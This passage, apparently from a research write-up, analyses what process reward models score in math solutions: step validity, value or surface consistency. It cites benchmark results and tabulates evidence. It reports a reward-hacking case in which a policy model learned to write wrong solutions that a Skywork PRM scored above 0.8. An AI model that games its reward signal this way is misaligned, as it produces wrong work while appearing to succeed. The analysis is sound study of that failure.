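of the gain. The other 57% is not necessarily better reasoning, given how few answers were right. Rewording had hardly affected a larger Skywork PRM's scores for ordinary solutions, so a test on ordinary text can miss a sensitivity to style that training later exploits.

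A high F1 on ProcessBench is little evidence that a PRM will withstand optimization. Qwen's PRM averages 73.5, Cheng and colleagues' PRM 57.5 and the unsupervised PRM about 48, yet only the unsupervised one lasted through complete training runs. The base models and training set-ups differ, so these results don't rank the PRMs, but they do show that withstanding optimization is a separate ability from finding errors in ordinary solutions.

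Process rewards sometimes help in training. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents did better with them than with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. With outcome rewards alone, the agents' responses became less varied after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising.

### Validity, value or surface consistency

The next table compares the main results with what each account predicts.

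| Result | Step validity | Value | Surface consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM scores fall when the steps no longer fit the answer | fits | fits partly | fits |
| Deleting the problem changes scores little | fits | fits | fits |
| Changing the problem's numbers lowers scores | fits | fits | fits |
| The Qwen PRM penalizes an unused assumption | fits | does not fit | fits partly |
| The Skywork PRM mostly ignores it | does not fit | fits | fits |
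| The Qwen PRM gives a harmless opening to a hard problem full marks | fits | does not fit | fits |
| A Skywork PRM comes to score wrong solutions above 0.8 | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

The best-known tests, deleting the problem and changing its numbers, do not distinguish the accounts. Replacing the steps distinguishes them only slightly. An ideal value model would give the same score after this change, because the final answer is still right, but a real one may have to use the steps as evidence of whether the answer is right.

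The harmless opening is more informative. A model that almost never solves AIME problems has a value near zero after its first sentence, and even a much stronger solver would not justify a score of 1.0. But the sentence contains no mistake, so this failure is evidence that the Qwen PRM judges steps, and that correct steps alone are a poor training target. The PRM also finds flaws in many solutions with right answers, which is further evidence that it judges steps.

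A Skywork PRM is the clearest example of scores that seem to depend on surface consistency. By the last step of a wrong solution, value and prefix correctness are both zero, so neither can explain the PRM's high scores for wrong solutions. But a model learned to write these solutions in order to score well, and the PRM may rely on better evidence when it scores ordinary solutions.

There is little direct evidence on value. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial solutions from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. This rate is a partial solution's value when the weaker model continues it, and open reward models' scores did not track it. The result is evidence against the scores measuring how helpful a partial solution is in general, but a PRM could still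 estimate value well for the model that supplied its training data.

Surface consistency fits every row at least partly, mainly because it predicts so little. In algebra, it also overlaps with validity, since recognising that "5x = 6x − 7" does not follow from "5x = 2(3x − 7)" means both finding an inconsistency between two lines and checking a step. The accounts predict different scores when a false statement looks natural. Suppose a solution to the algebra problem began with "the denominator is 3x + 7" and continued without a slip, so that every later line agreed with the one before. A step checker should lower its score at that line, a value model should lower its score only to the extent that the solver is unlikely to go back and correct the error, and a verifier that compares each line only with its neighbours should not lower its score at all.
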